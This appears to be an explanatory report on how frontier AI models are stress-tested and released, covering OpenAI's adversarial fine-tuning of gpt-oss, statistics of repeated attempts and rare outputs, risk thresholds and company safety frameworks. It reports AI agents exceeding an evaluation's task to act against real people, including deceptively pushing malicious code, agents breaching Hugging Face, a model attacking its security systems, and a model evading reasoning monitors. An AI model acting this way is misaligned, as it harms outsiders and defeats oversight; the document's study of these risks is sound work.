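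### The attacker in the gpt-oss study

OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models concentrated on the strongest attacker. The company released the two models with open weights on 5 August 2025, so anyone can download the parameters and run or change a private copy. A developer can filter requests to a closed model and cut off users who misuse it, but it loses both controls once the weights are public. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, people can remove the safeguards from such models quickly and cheaply, and developers cannot undo a release. AISI therefore considers it crucial to test an open-weight model after adversarial fine-tuning.

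Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, while a determined attacker will use an altered one. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, these OpenAI researchers acted as the attacker on the larger one, gpt-oss-120b.

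The imagined attacker knows machine learning, has strong training infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend perhaps seven figures in dollars on computing. This attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, though the obstacle may be skill more than money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum, but it excludes the cost of earlier experiments.

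Wallace and colleagues trained the model to comply with requests it had learned to refuse, and trained it further in either biology or hacking. They used OpenAI's own training tools, which few attackers could match. They left out AI self-improvement, the third field that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was not close to a dangerous level there. They described their methods only in outline and kept the altered models private.

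The study tested whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. The attacker in the study was an expert, although the threshold concerns novices. This makes sense if an expert alters the model and posts it where novices can download it. Some of the training data took more expertise to build than a novice would have, and Wallace and colleagues saw this as a way to estimate the most help a novice could get.

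### Biology

The most striking change came on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20 per cent. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model passed the expert baseline. Testing only the released version would have missed that the model could outscore experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting the model use a web browser.

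The altered model still fell short of the expert baselines on laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions. Each describes a published procedure containing a serious error and the bad result it produced, then asks for the fix. Every model scored below the median expert, who got 42 per cent. OpenAI also built a test from 52 procedures that experts had used in their own laboratories and that are not online. Every model scored below 36.4 per cent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

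Whether a model beats the experts can depend on which expert score the tester compares it with. One multiple-choice test covers tacit knowledge, the kind people normally learn by doing the work. Every model beat the 63 per cent scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80 per cent that experts score as a group when their most common answer to each question is taken as the group's answer.

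To judge how dangerous the altered model was, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the tacit-knowledge test but scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

If o3 is below High, a model that is no better than o3 should be below High too. This argument depends on the earlier judgement of o3, which seems to have been close. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also just begun to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

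### Hacking

The attempt to improve the model's hacking achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. On these, the altered model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the altered model scored three points below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

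They then tried other ways to raise the score, such as training the model on records of successful solutions or having it propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four points, and none would have brought the model level with o3.

The model had less hidden ability to bring out in hacking than in biology. The original model never refused these exercises, so training it not to refuse could not help. The altered model did not try its web browser in 74 per cent of runs, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent. Most of its failures were ones an agent could make on any long task, such as misunderstanding time limits, waiting on slow commands, dropping promising approaches and guessing.

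Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that specialist training added little, since the model already had extensive general training as an agent. METR's elicitation guidelines suggest another reading, because METR would have testers repair some failures of this kind by hand or through the scaffold. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their scaffolds were simple and that other researchers had gained from more elaborate ones. The limit of four points therefore applies only to the few methods they tried.

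### Stated limits and METR's review

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to release.

Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons why they might have fallen short of the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and had gaps, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker might gain by putting it back. However, o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way, did no better on the biology tests, which is some evidence against an easy gain. Most of the tests were harmless proxies, and some scores had a margin of error of several points.

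They also did not alter the rival open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, in the same way. The comparison therefore understates what those models could do if an attacker altered them, and makes gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it probably is. This error is a cautious one when the claim is that gpt-oss adds little danger, but the study did not measure how dangerous the rivals could become.

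METR reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. It did not assess the model as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records from a trial run on o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's own table shows eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, and one of three requests for information. OpenAI did not adopt the single suggestion about safeguards. The difference may come from METR's urgent request for clear criteria for High. OpenAI has not published such criteria, and METR counts the request as only partly met. METR considered the other five urgent recommendations implemented.

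OpenAI also had advice from SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. It counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and acted on 11. It declined a proposal to use a stronger scaffold in all the tests because it expected limited gains. That refusal matters more than most, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledged simple scaffolds as one of the weaknesses.

METR also pointed out a gap in the choice of attacker. A biology start-up might do major retraining for legitimate purposes and publish the result. An attacker could then start from the improved model and get for free much of what the seven-figure budget was supposed to buy. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case, so METR did not assess it.

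### Repeated attempts

The calculation for Alder's ten attempts works for any number. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on one attempt has a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts and an over 99 per cent chance in 100. OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag exercise 16 times and reported pass@12, the share solved within 12 attempts.

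By this formula, repeated attempts should soon solve almost any exercise, but the results improved much more slowly. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's scores on the professional exercises and estimated that it would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent. If every exercise had a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt, 28 attempts would be enough.

Their curve replaces k, the number of attempts, with k^α in the formula, where α accounts for correlation between attempts. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only ten independent ones. They attributed the slow progress to this correlation.

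Differences in difficulty produce the same slowdown. The table compares two invented sets of 100 exercises with the same average score on one attempt. In the even set, every exercise has a 5 per cent chance of success. In the mixed set, 25 exercises have a 19 per cent chance and the other 75 have a 0.3 per cent chance.

| Attempts per exercise | Even set: share solved | Mixed set: share solved |
|---|---|---|
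| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 12 | 46% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | 44% |
| 366 | almost 100% | 75% |

In the mixed set, the model soon solves the easier exercises, and nearly all the remaining attempts go into the hard ones. The mixture was designed to come close to the study's figure, and real exercises will vary less neatly.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. On any single problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same fraction with each extra attempt. Across a whole set, the average failure rate falls much more slowly, shrinking by the same fraction only each time the number of attempts doubles. This is a power law, and a small number of very hard problems is enough to cause it. One small model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power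 law, because the attacks eventually got past its refusals on every prompt and no hard cases were left to slow the average.

When a tester pools exercises of varying difficulty, attempts at the same exercise will appear correlated, even if each attempt starts afresh and one failure does not cause the next. A failure is evidence that the exercise is hard, so another failure on it is more likely.

A well-funded group working out of sight on its own machines may be able to make 367 attempts, but Wallace and colleagues thought that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The 75 per cent is also an average over exercises, and few attackers care about the average. In the mixed set, an attacker who can choose an easy target has a 92 per cent chance of success within 12 attempts, while one who must break a particular hard target has a chance of under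 4 per cent.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Repeated attempts at a single request matter, but a public model also receives a vast number of different requests, and a few may be far more dangerous than anything in the test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate from a much smaller sample how dangerous the worst requests will be.

A worst-case test can begin with the elicitation probability of a request, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Sampling many answers, or reading the probabilities the model assigns to its words, may reveal that this chance is one in 10,000 rather than zero.

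For each request with elicitation probability p, Jones and colleagues calculate a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, gives them reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If ψ is the score that only one request in n exceeds, then

log(1/n) = aψ + b

where a and b are constants. The score therefore rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

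In a hypothetical case, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. As the number of requests grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase. The worst request in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. Someone running the 1,000-request test would not expect to see a harmful answer, but the forecast is that someone who finds the worst request in 100,000 and repeats it 60 times will probably get one.

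Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A helpful-only version of Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers checked forecasts from small samples against the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

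Across all the settings for the single worst request, 72 per cent of the forecasts were that close, but the average miss was about fiftyfold, so some must have been badly wrong. The method underestimated 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

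The total risk across all requests matters as well as the risk from the worst one. If pᵢ is the chance that request i produces a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of n requests does so is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A million requests, each with a one-in-a-million chance, together have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found that this total risk could be high in their data even when no single request was likely to produce a harmful answer.

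The forecasts also had some success with misaligned actions, such as choosing to gain power or avoid shutdown, although these were tested only with artificial multiple-choice questions. All the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, and commercial models handle billions. The method also assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and adapts breaks that assumption, so a forecast of rare outputs can't replace a test with a capable attacker. But searching directly for the worst request can turn up a failure too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss a failure by looking in the wrong place.

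### The missing probability

One objection to worst-case testing is that it does not estimate how likely the worst case is. Wallace and colleagues estimated what a skilled group with a seven-figure budget could get out of gpt-oss, but not how many such groups exist, how many want to cause mass harm, or how often they would succeed outside a test. A government that acted on worst cases alone could spend heavily on remote dangers and neglect likely ones. Another objection is that test results may not generalize. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a model that succeeds at a task can do at least that much, but it is unclear how well an ability shown in one context will carry over to another.

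Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out the likelihood of misuse. This works well when the result is low, because if even a strong attacker cannot get a model past a dangerous level, the developer does not need to know how many such attackers there are. When the result is high, the developer needs at least a rough probability of misuse to weigh the danger against the drawbacks of safeguards or delay. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues cover part of that probability, the chance that a stream of requests brings out a harmful answer, but not the chance that someone then acts on it.

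The word "plausible" also requires a judgement of probability, because somebody has to decide which attackers to leave out. The gpt-oss study left out anyone able to build a comparable model from scratch, which makes sense because such an attacker gains little from a free one. The seven-figure budget is harder to defend, since a different team could reasonably have chosen six or eight figures.

### Marginal and absolute risk

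OpenAI's second argument for releasing gpt-oss was that people could already download models nearly as capable. This is a claim about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. Absolute risk is the danger of the model itself, whatever else is available.

The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell within weeks, while OpenAI was still measuring it, although the model itself was no less dangerous. OpenAI first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Then other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found were competitive with the altered gpt-oss on the biology tests.

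Marginal risk is worth considering, because withholding a model does little good if an attacker can download an equivalent, and it denies researchers the benefits of an open model. But this reasoning causes trouble when many developers use it in turn. Suppose the dangerous level on some test is 60, and the best open model scores 45. Five companies then release models in succession, each scoring three points higher than the last. Each company can truthfully say that its release adds little, and three points may be within the test's margin of error, but the fifth model scores 60. After that, the argument is even easier to make, since any later model of the same strength adds nothing.

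Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could reach a high level of danger without any clear jump, and wrote that developers should consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI also applied an absolute standard to gpt-oss by requiring the altered model to stay below High. The objection therefore applies most strongly to developers that rely on marginal risk alone.

### Hazards of realistic testing

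A worst-case test can be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues had to create a more harmful version of their own model to learn what an attacker could do, and then keep it from leaking. Testing agents carries a further risk because the agent takes actions during the test.

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking evaluation 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations online. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no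 evidence of real-world harm.

The agents used access that AISI had given them, so they had not escaped from the test environment. The behaviour began on 25 July. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. They caught it through general monitoring, because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation.

AISI concluded that its own choices had helped cause the incident. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents sometimes went too far even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI could not yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or to what extent the agent believed the situation was fictional.

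AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that by 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. Later in October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

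Tighter controls may make a worst-case test less accurate, because a real attacker's agent can use the whole internet. If a model needs a tool that the testers have blocked, its score will be too low. AISI hopes to avoid this with fine-grained controls that keep the test realistic. Testers need to report any access they do block along with the score, because a real attacker wouldn't face the same restriction.

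## How does a test result become a decision about release?

In the simplest scheme, a developer sets a threshold in advance and adds safeguards or withholds the model if its test score exceeds that threshold. In practice, companies rarely act on the score alone. They allow for what the test may have missed, consider other evidence and leave the decision to a few senior people. How much the test result affects the decision depends on how precisely the company defined its threshold and how much freedom those people have to interpret the evidence.

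### Risk, capability and alert thresholds

A risk threshold sets how much harm, at what probability, is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". A threshold for AI might limit how much a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

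A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Testing for an ability is much easier than estimating the chance of an attack. Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies had set capability thresholds but no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold of 10^25 calculations in training. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, since it is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.

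One recommended method is to set a risk threshold first and derive a capability threshold from it. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most one chance in 1,000 a year of a particular kind of mass-casualty attack. Analysts believe that two groups a year attempt such an attack but lack one skill, and that one in 100 of them would succeed if they had it. A model that gave the skill to every group would add about 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, or one chance in 50 a year. To stay within the limit, the model may supply the skill to no more than 5 per cent of the groups, because 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the model would exceed that share. Testers then need a proxy task that shows when a model has reached this level.

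The calculation depends on the number of groups, which nobody can count reliably. If 20 groups a year try, the permitted 5 per cent falls to 0.5 per cent. For this reason Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. Writing down an acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after a bad result, that the risk was acceptable all along. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, which Koessler and colleagues count as an argument against risk thresholds. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that capability thresholds can contain an implicit tolerance for risk. A company that sets only a capability threshold has still accepted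 some level of risk without stating it.

An alert threshold sits below the capability threshold and triggers a review. Google DeepMind uses the term in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, where the capability thresholds are called "critical capability levels". The company runs early-warning tests and sets the alert threshold low enough that a model should reach it before it reaches the critical level. When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and plan a response, even if the model is not dangerous.

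### From 38 to 62

The gap between the alert threshold and the capability threshold is a safety margin. Raman and colleagues recommend "adequate margins of safety" to cover uncertainty in risk estimates and safeguards. The size of an adequate margin depends on what could make the score too low.

Suppose a model called Rowan solves 38 per cent of 250 hacking tasks, and its developer has decided that 60 per cent is the capability threshold. The developer adds three allowances:

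| | Points |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 38 |
| Sampling error | 6 |
| Better elicitation after release | 8 |
| Growth before the next test | 10 |
| Total | 62 |

The 6 allows for chance in which tasks were chosen. With 250 tasks, the score will usually fall within 6 points of the true rate on tasks of this kind. The 8 is a guess at what users will gain from better prompts and tools. It happens to equal METR's gain from its best scaffold with GPT-4, but that is no reason to expect the same gain from Rowan. The 10 covers updates and further training in the months before the developer tests again.

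The raw score is 22 points below the threshold, but the total is 2 points above it. The developer therefore cannot rule out that Rowan is dangerous, though it has not shown that Rowan is.

Adding the allowances in full is cautious because it assumes the worst about the sampling error. If the allowances of 8 and 10 points for better tools and further training are exactly right, the best forecast for Rowan is 56, and the chance that the true figure is above 60 is about one in ten. A risk threshold is needed to decide whether that chance is acceptable. Combining the allowances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares is unsuitable here. That method is for independent random errors that are as likely to lower a score as to raise it, and better tools and further training nearly always raise it. It would give about 14 points, for a total of 52, and make Rowan look safe.

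The developer can legitimately shrink the margin by gathering more evidence. With 1,000 tasks, the sampling error falls to 3 points and the total to 59. Further work on elicitation replaces a guess with a measurement. If it raised the score to 41, and the team had good reason to expect only 2 more points, the total would again be 59. A developer could also reach 59 by simply lowering its growth allowance from 10 points to 7, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from an honest revision. The allowances, like the threshold, therefore need to be fixed before the test.

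The alert threshold is 60 minus the 24 points of allowances, which is 36. A raw score of 36 or more should start a review, so Rowan's score of 38 does.

### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and describes two levels of ability in each. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. OpenAI has committed to halt further development of such a model until it has specified those safeguards.

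OpenAI tries to elicit as much from a model as the attacker in its threat model could. Its testers use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses, and they fine-tune the model if the company plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats each round's result as a lower bound on what people will manage later, which is the reason for an allowance like Rowan's 8 points, though the framework does not specify its size.

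OpenAI runs automated tests first. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability, much like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has reached that level, conclude that it has not, or ask for closer study, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts. Its conclusion reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

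Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but that since April 2025 it has been willing to release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. OpenAI's policy also allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit the problem with marginal risk, in which each release looks harmless compared with the last one, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the most important condition, the one on overall risk.

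OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It covers smaller disasters, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, its two upper tiers repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. In this document, OpenAI commits to safety margins and reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". It also acknowledges that a poor result on some tests helps rule out a dangerous ability, but a good result does not establish that the model has it.

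### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the law

Anthropic has moved away from fixed lines. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained this commitment and tied it to "AI Safety Levels", sets of security and deployment measures that become stricter as models become more capable.

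In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this scheme with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned some of its obligations into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a careful company that falls behind loses its influence on safety. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, and that it promised to match a competitor's measures if they work better and cost about the same.

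Anthropic has replaced its old commitments mostly with reporting. It now writes Risk Reports, which assess its overall risk and go further than the documents that accompany each model, and it publishes a list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a section on outside reviewers and covers the AI Safety Levels only in an appendix. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body meant to be independent of investors, has been able to request an outside review, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Outside review strengthens the check on the company's reasoning, but reviewers have less to hold the company to when it has not specified what test result would stop a release.

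Google DeepMind kept its critical capability levels when it updated its framework in September 2025. Its testers equip a model with scaffolding to measure the systems people are likely to build with it. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company's own safety councils review the response.

Neither the European nor the Californian rules set the threshold scores. The EU's Code of Practice calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, but each company defines its own risk tiers and safety margins and justifies its decisions to the European Commission's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their own frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as trusting companies to design their practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. They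 argue that SB 53 generates evidence for later laws, but that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

| | What triggers safeguards or review | Who decides, and who checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in one of three fields | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees |
| Anthropic | The company's own overall assessment of risk | The company; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review |
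| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, with alert thresholds below them | The company, through its safety councils |
| EU Code of Practice | Tiers that each company defines, with safety margins | The company, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Thresholds that each company writes and publishes | The company; state bodies can check its claims |

In every row, the company decides. The two sets of rules add an outside check, but only against a threshold the company set itself.

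### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic was still working under version 2.2 when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on planning how to acquire a biological weapon as those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, as it had for every earlier model, though it did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed it. It released Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards, including filters aimed at these weapons and stronger protection of the model's weights.

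The decision seems to have depended on the test result. On the same day and under the same policy, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, which had helped participants less, and kept it on the ordinary safeguards. The policy also required the developer to show that a model was below the threshold. If it had instead required proof of danger, Opus 4 would have stayed on the ordinary safeguards too.

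OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on its own computer. It treated the product as High in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in June 2025, as its models approached the High line, the company set out plans for stronger safeguards and more outside testing, before the final test was done. The test result therefore determined when the stricter treatment began, and the earlier preparation had made caution fairly easy. OpenAI released the product, and a few weeks later judged that the altered gpt-oss was below High.

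In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It again did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In all three cases the developer could not rule out danger and released the model with more safeguards, so none of them is an example of a test stopping a release.

### Astra

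GPT-6 Astra was a harder case for the framework. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had a Critical level of cyber ability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

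The *Preparedness Framework* rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met this standard, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light only between June and August in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two zero-days of its own. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser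 and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in the earlier cases, because the testers saw the dangerous ability itself. OpenAI still had to interpret it, since one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and it wrote that its investigation "all together" led to the conclusion. The two scores carried less weight than the expert work. A perfect score is weak evidence if the model may have memorised the test, and a saturated test can't show how much further the model could go.

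OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It first gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. For everyone else, it strengthened the safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent, so roughly one attempt in 12 still got past Astra. Filters and monitoring back up the refusals. In a test designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding security systems when their assigned task was too hard, Sol did so in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

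Monitoring had become a weaker protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. It could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. OpenAI had to weigh this against Astra's better refusals and behaviour, and its framework requires only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI has published a description of the ability that triggers the safeguards, but not how effective they must be.

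It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the tests and how much to an accident. While OpenAI was testing another unreleased model, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names both the accident and the preliminary findings on Astra as reasons for concern. The two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training followed the accident, and Astra's test results led to further restrictions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do, an error that the accident revealed.

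The framework's rule for Critical models also proved hard to apply. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. OpenAI had committed to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It paused some of the work, continued at a smaller scale under tighter controls, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Whether that counts as a halt depends on what "further development" covers. OpenAI was writing the Critical standard when it already had a model to judge by it, which thresholds set in advance are supposed to prevent.

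### A pause without a threshold

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic took more precautions than any framework required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He described the measures as first steps towards a law he would like to see, which would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies, and would limit the speed of AI development.

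The condition for ending the release pause concerns the filters, so a lower score on a test of dangerous ability would not end it. Test results may well have informed the decision to pause, but Anthropic did not present the pause as the automatic result of crossing a threshold. The company paused nine months after giving up its formal commitment to do so, which shows that a company can hold back a release without a written threshold. Such a threshold matters most when a company's leaders would prefer not to pause, and Anthropic's decision does not show what happens then.

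### Unpublished lines and the defence of judgment

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement is a generational leap, like the one from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Outsiders with access to the company's records could check whether this had happened. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is harder to assess, because it depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and careful assessors could disagree about what is meaningful.

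In its gpt-oss review, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for a High rating, but OpenAI has not published any. The indicative thresholds might serve as such criteria, because OpenAI fixes them before testing, but the framework does not list them. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version isn't much of a commitment. The post's main criticism of the thresholds concerns cybersecurity, the only field in which a High rating brings safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour.

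Other companies have the same problem. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published scores for the frameworks of 12 companies, which ranged from 8 to 35 per cent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would accept, or specified the ability at which they would pause development. Low scores are not surprising in a young field, since nuclear power and aviation had decades of accidents to learn from before they settled on numerical risk limits. SaferAI also graded documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents require.

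Developers reply that no single score deserves that much trust. OpenAI's framework has its advisory group weigh, among other things, how sound the method behind a result was. The tests of 2026 support this. Astra's 100 per cent on ExploitBench might have come from memory, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the cheating. A company committed to acting on such a figure could have badly overestimated or underestimated the risk. A published cut-off score also gives a developer a target to stay just under.

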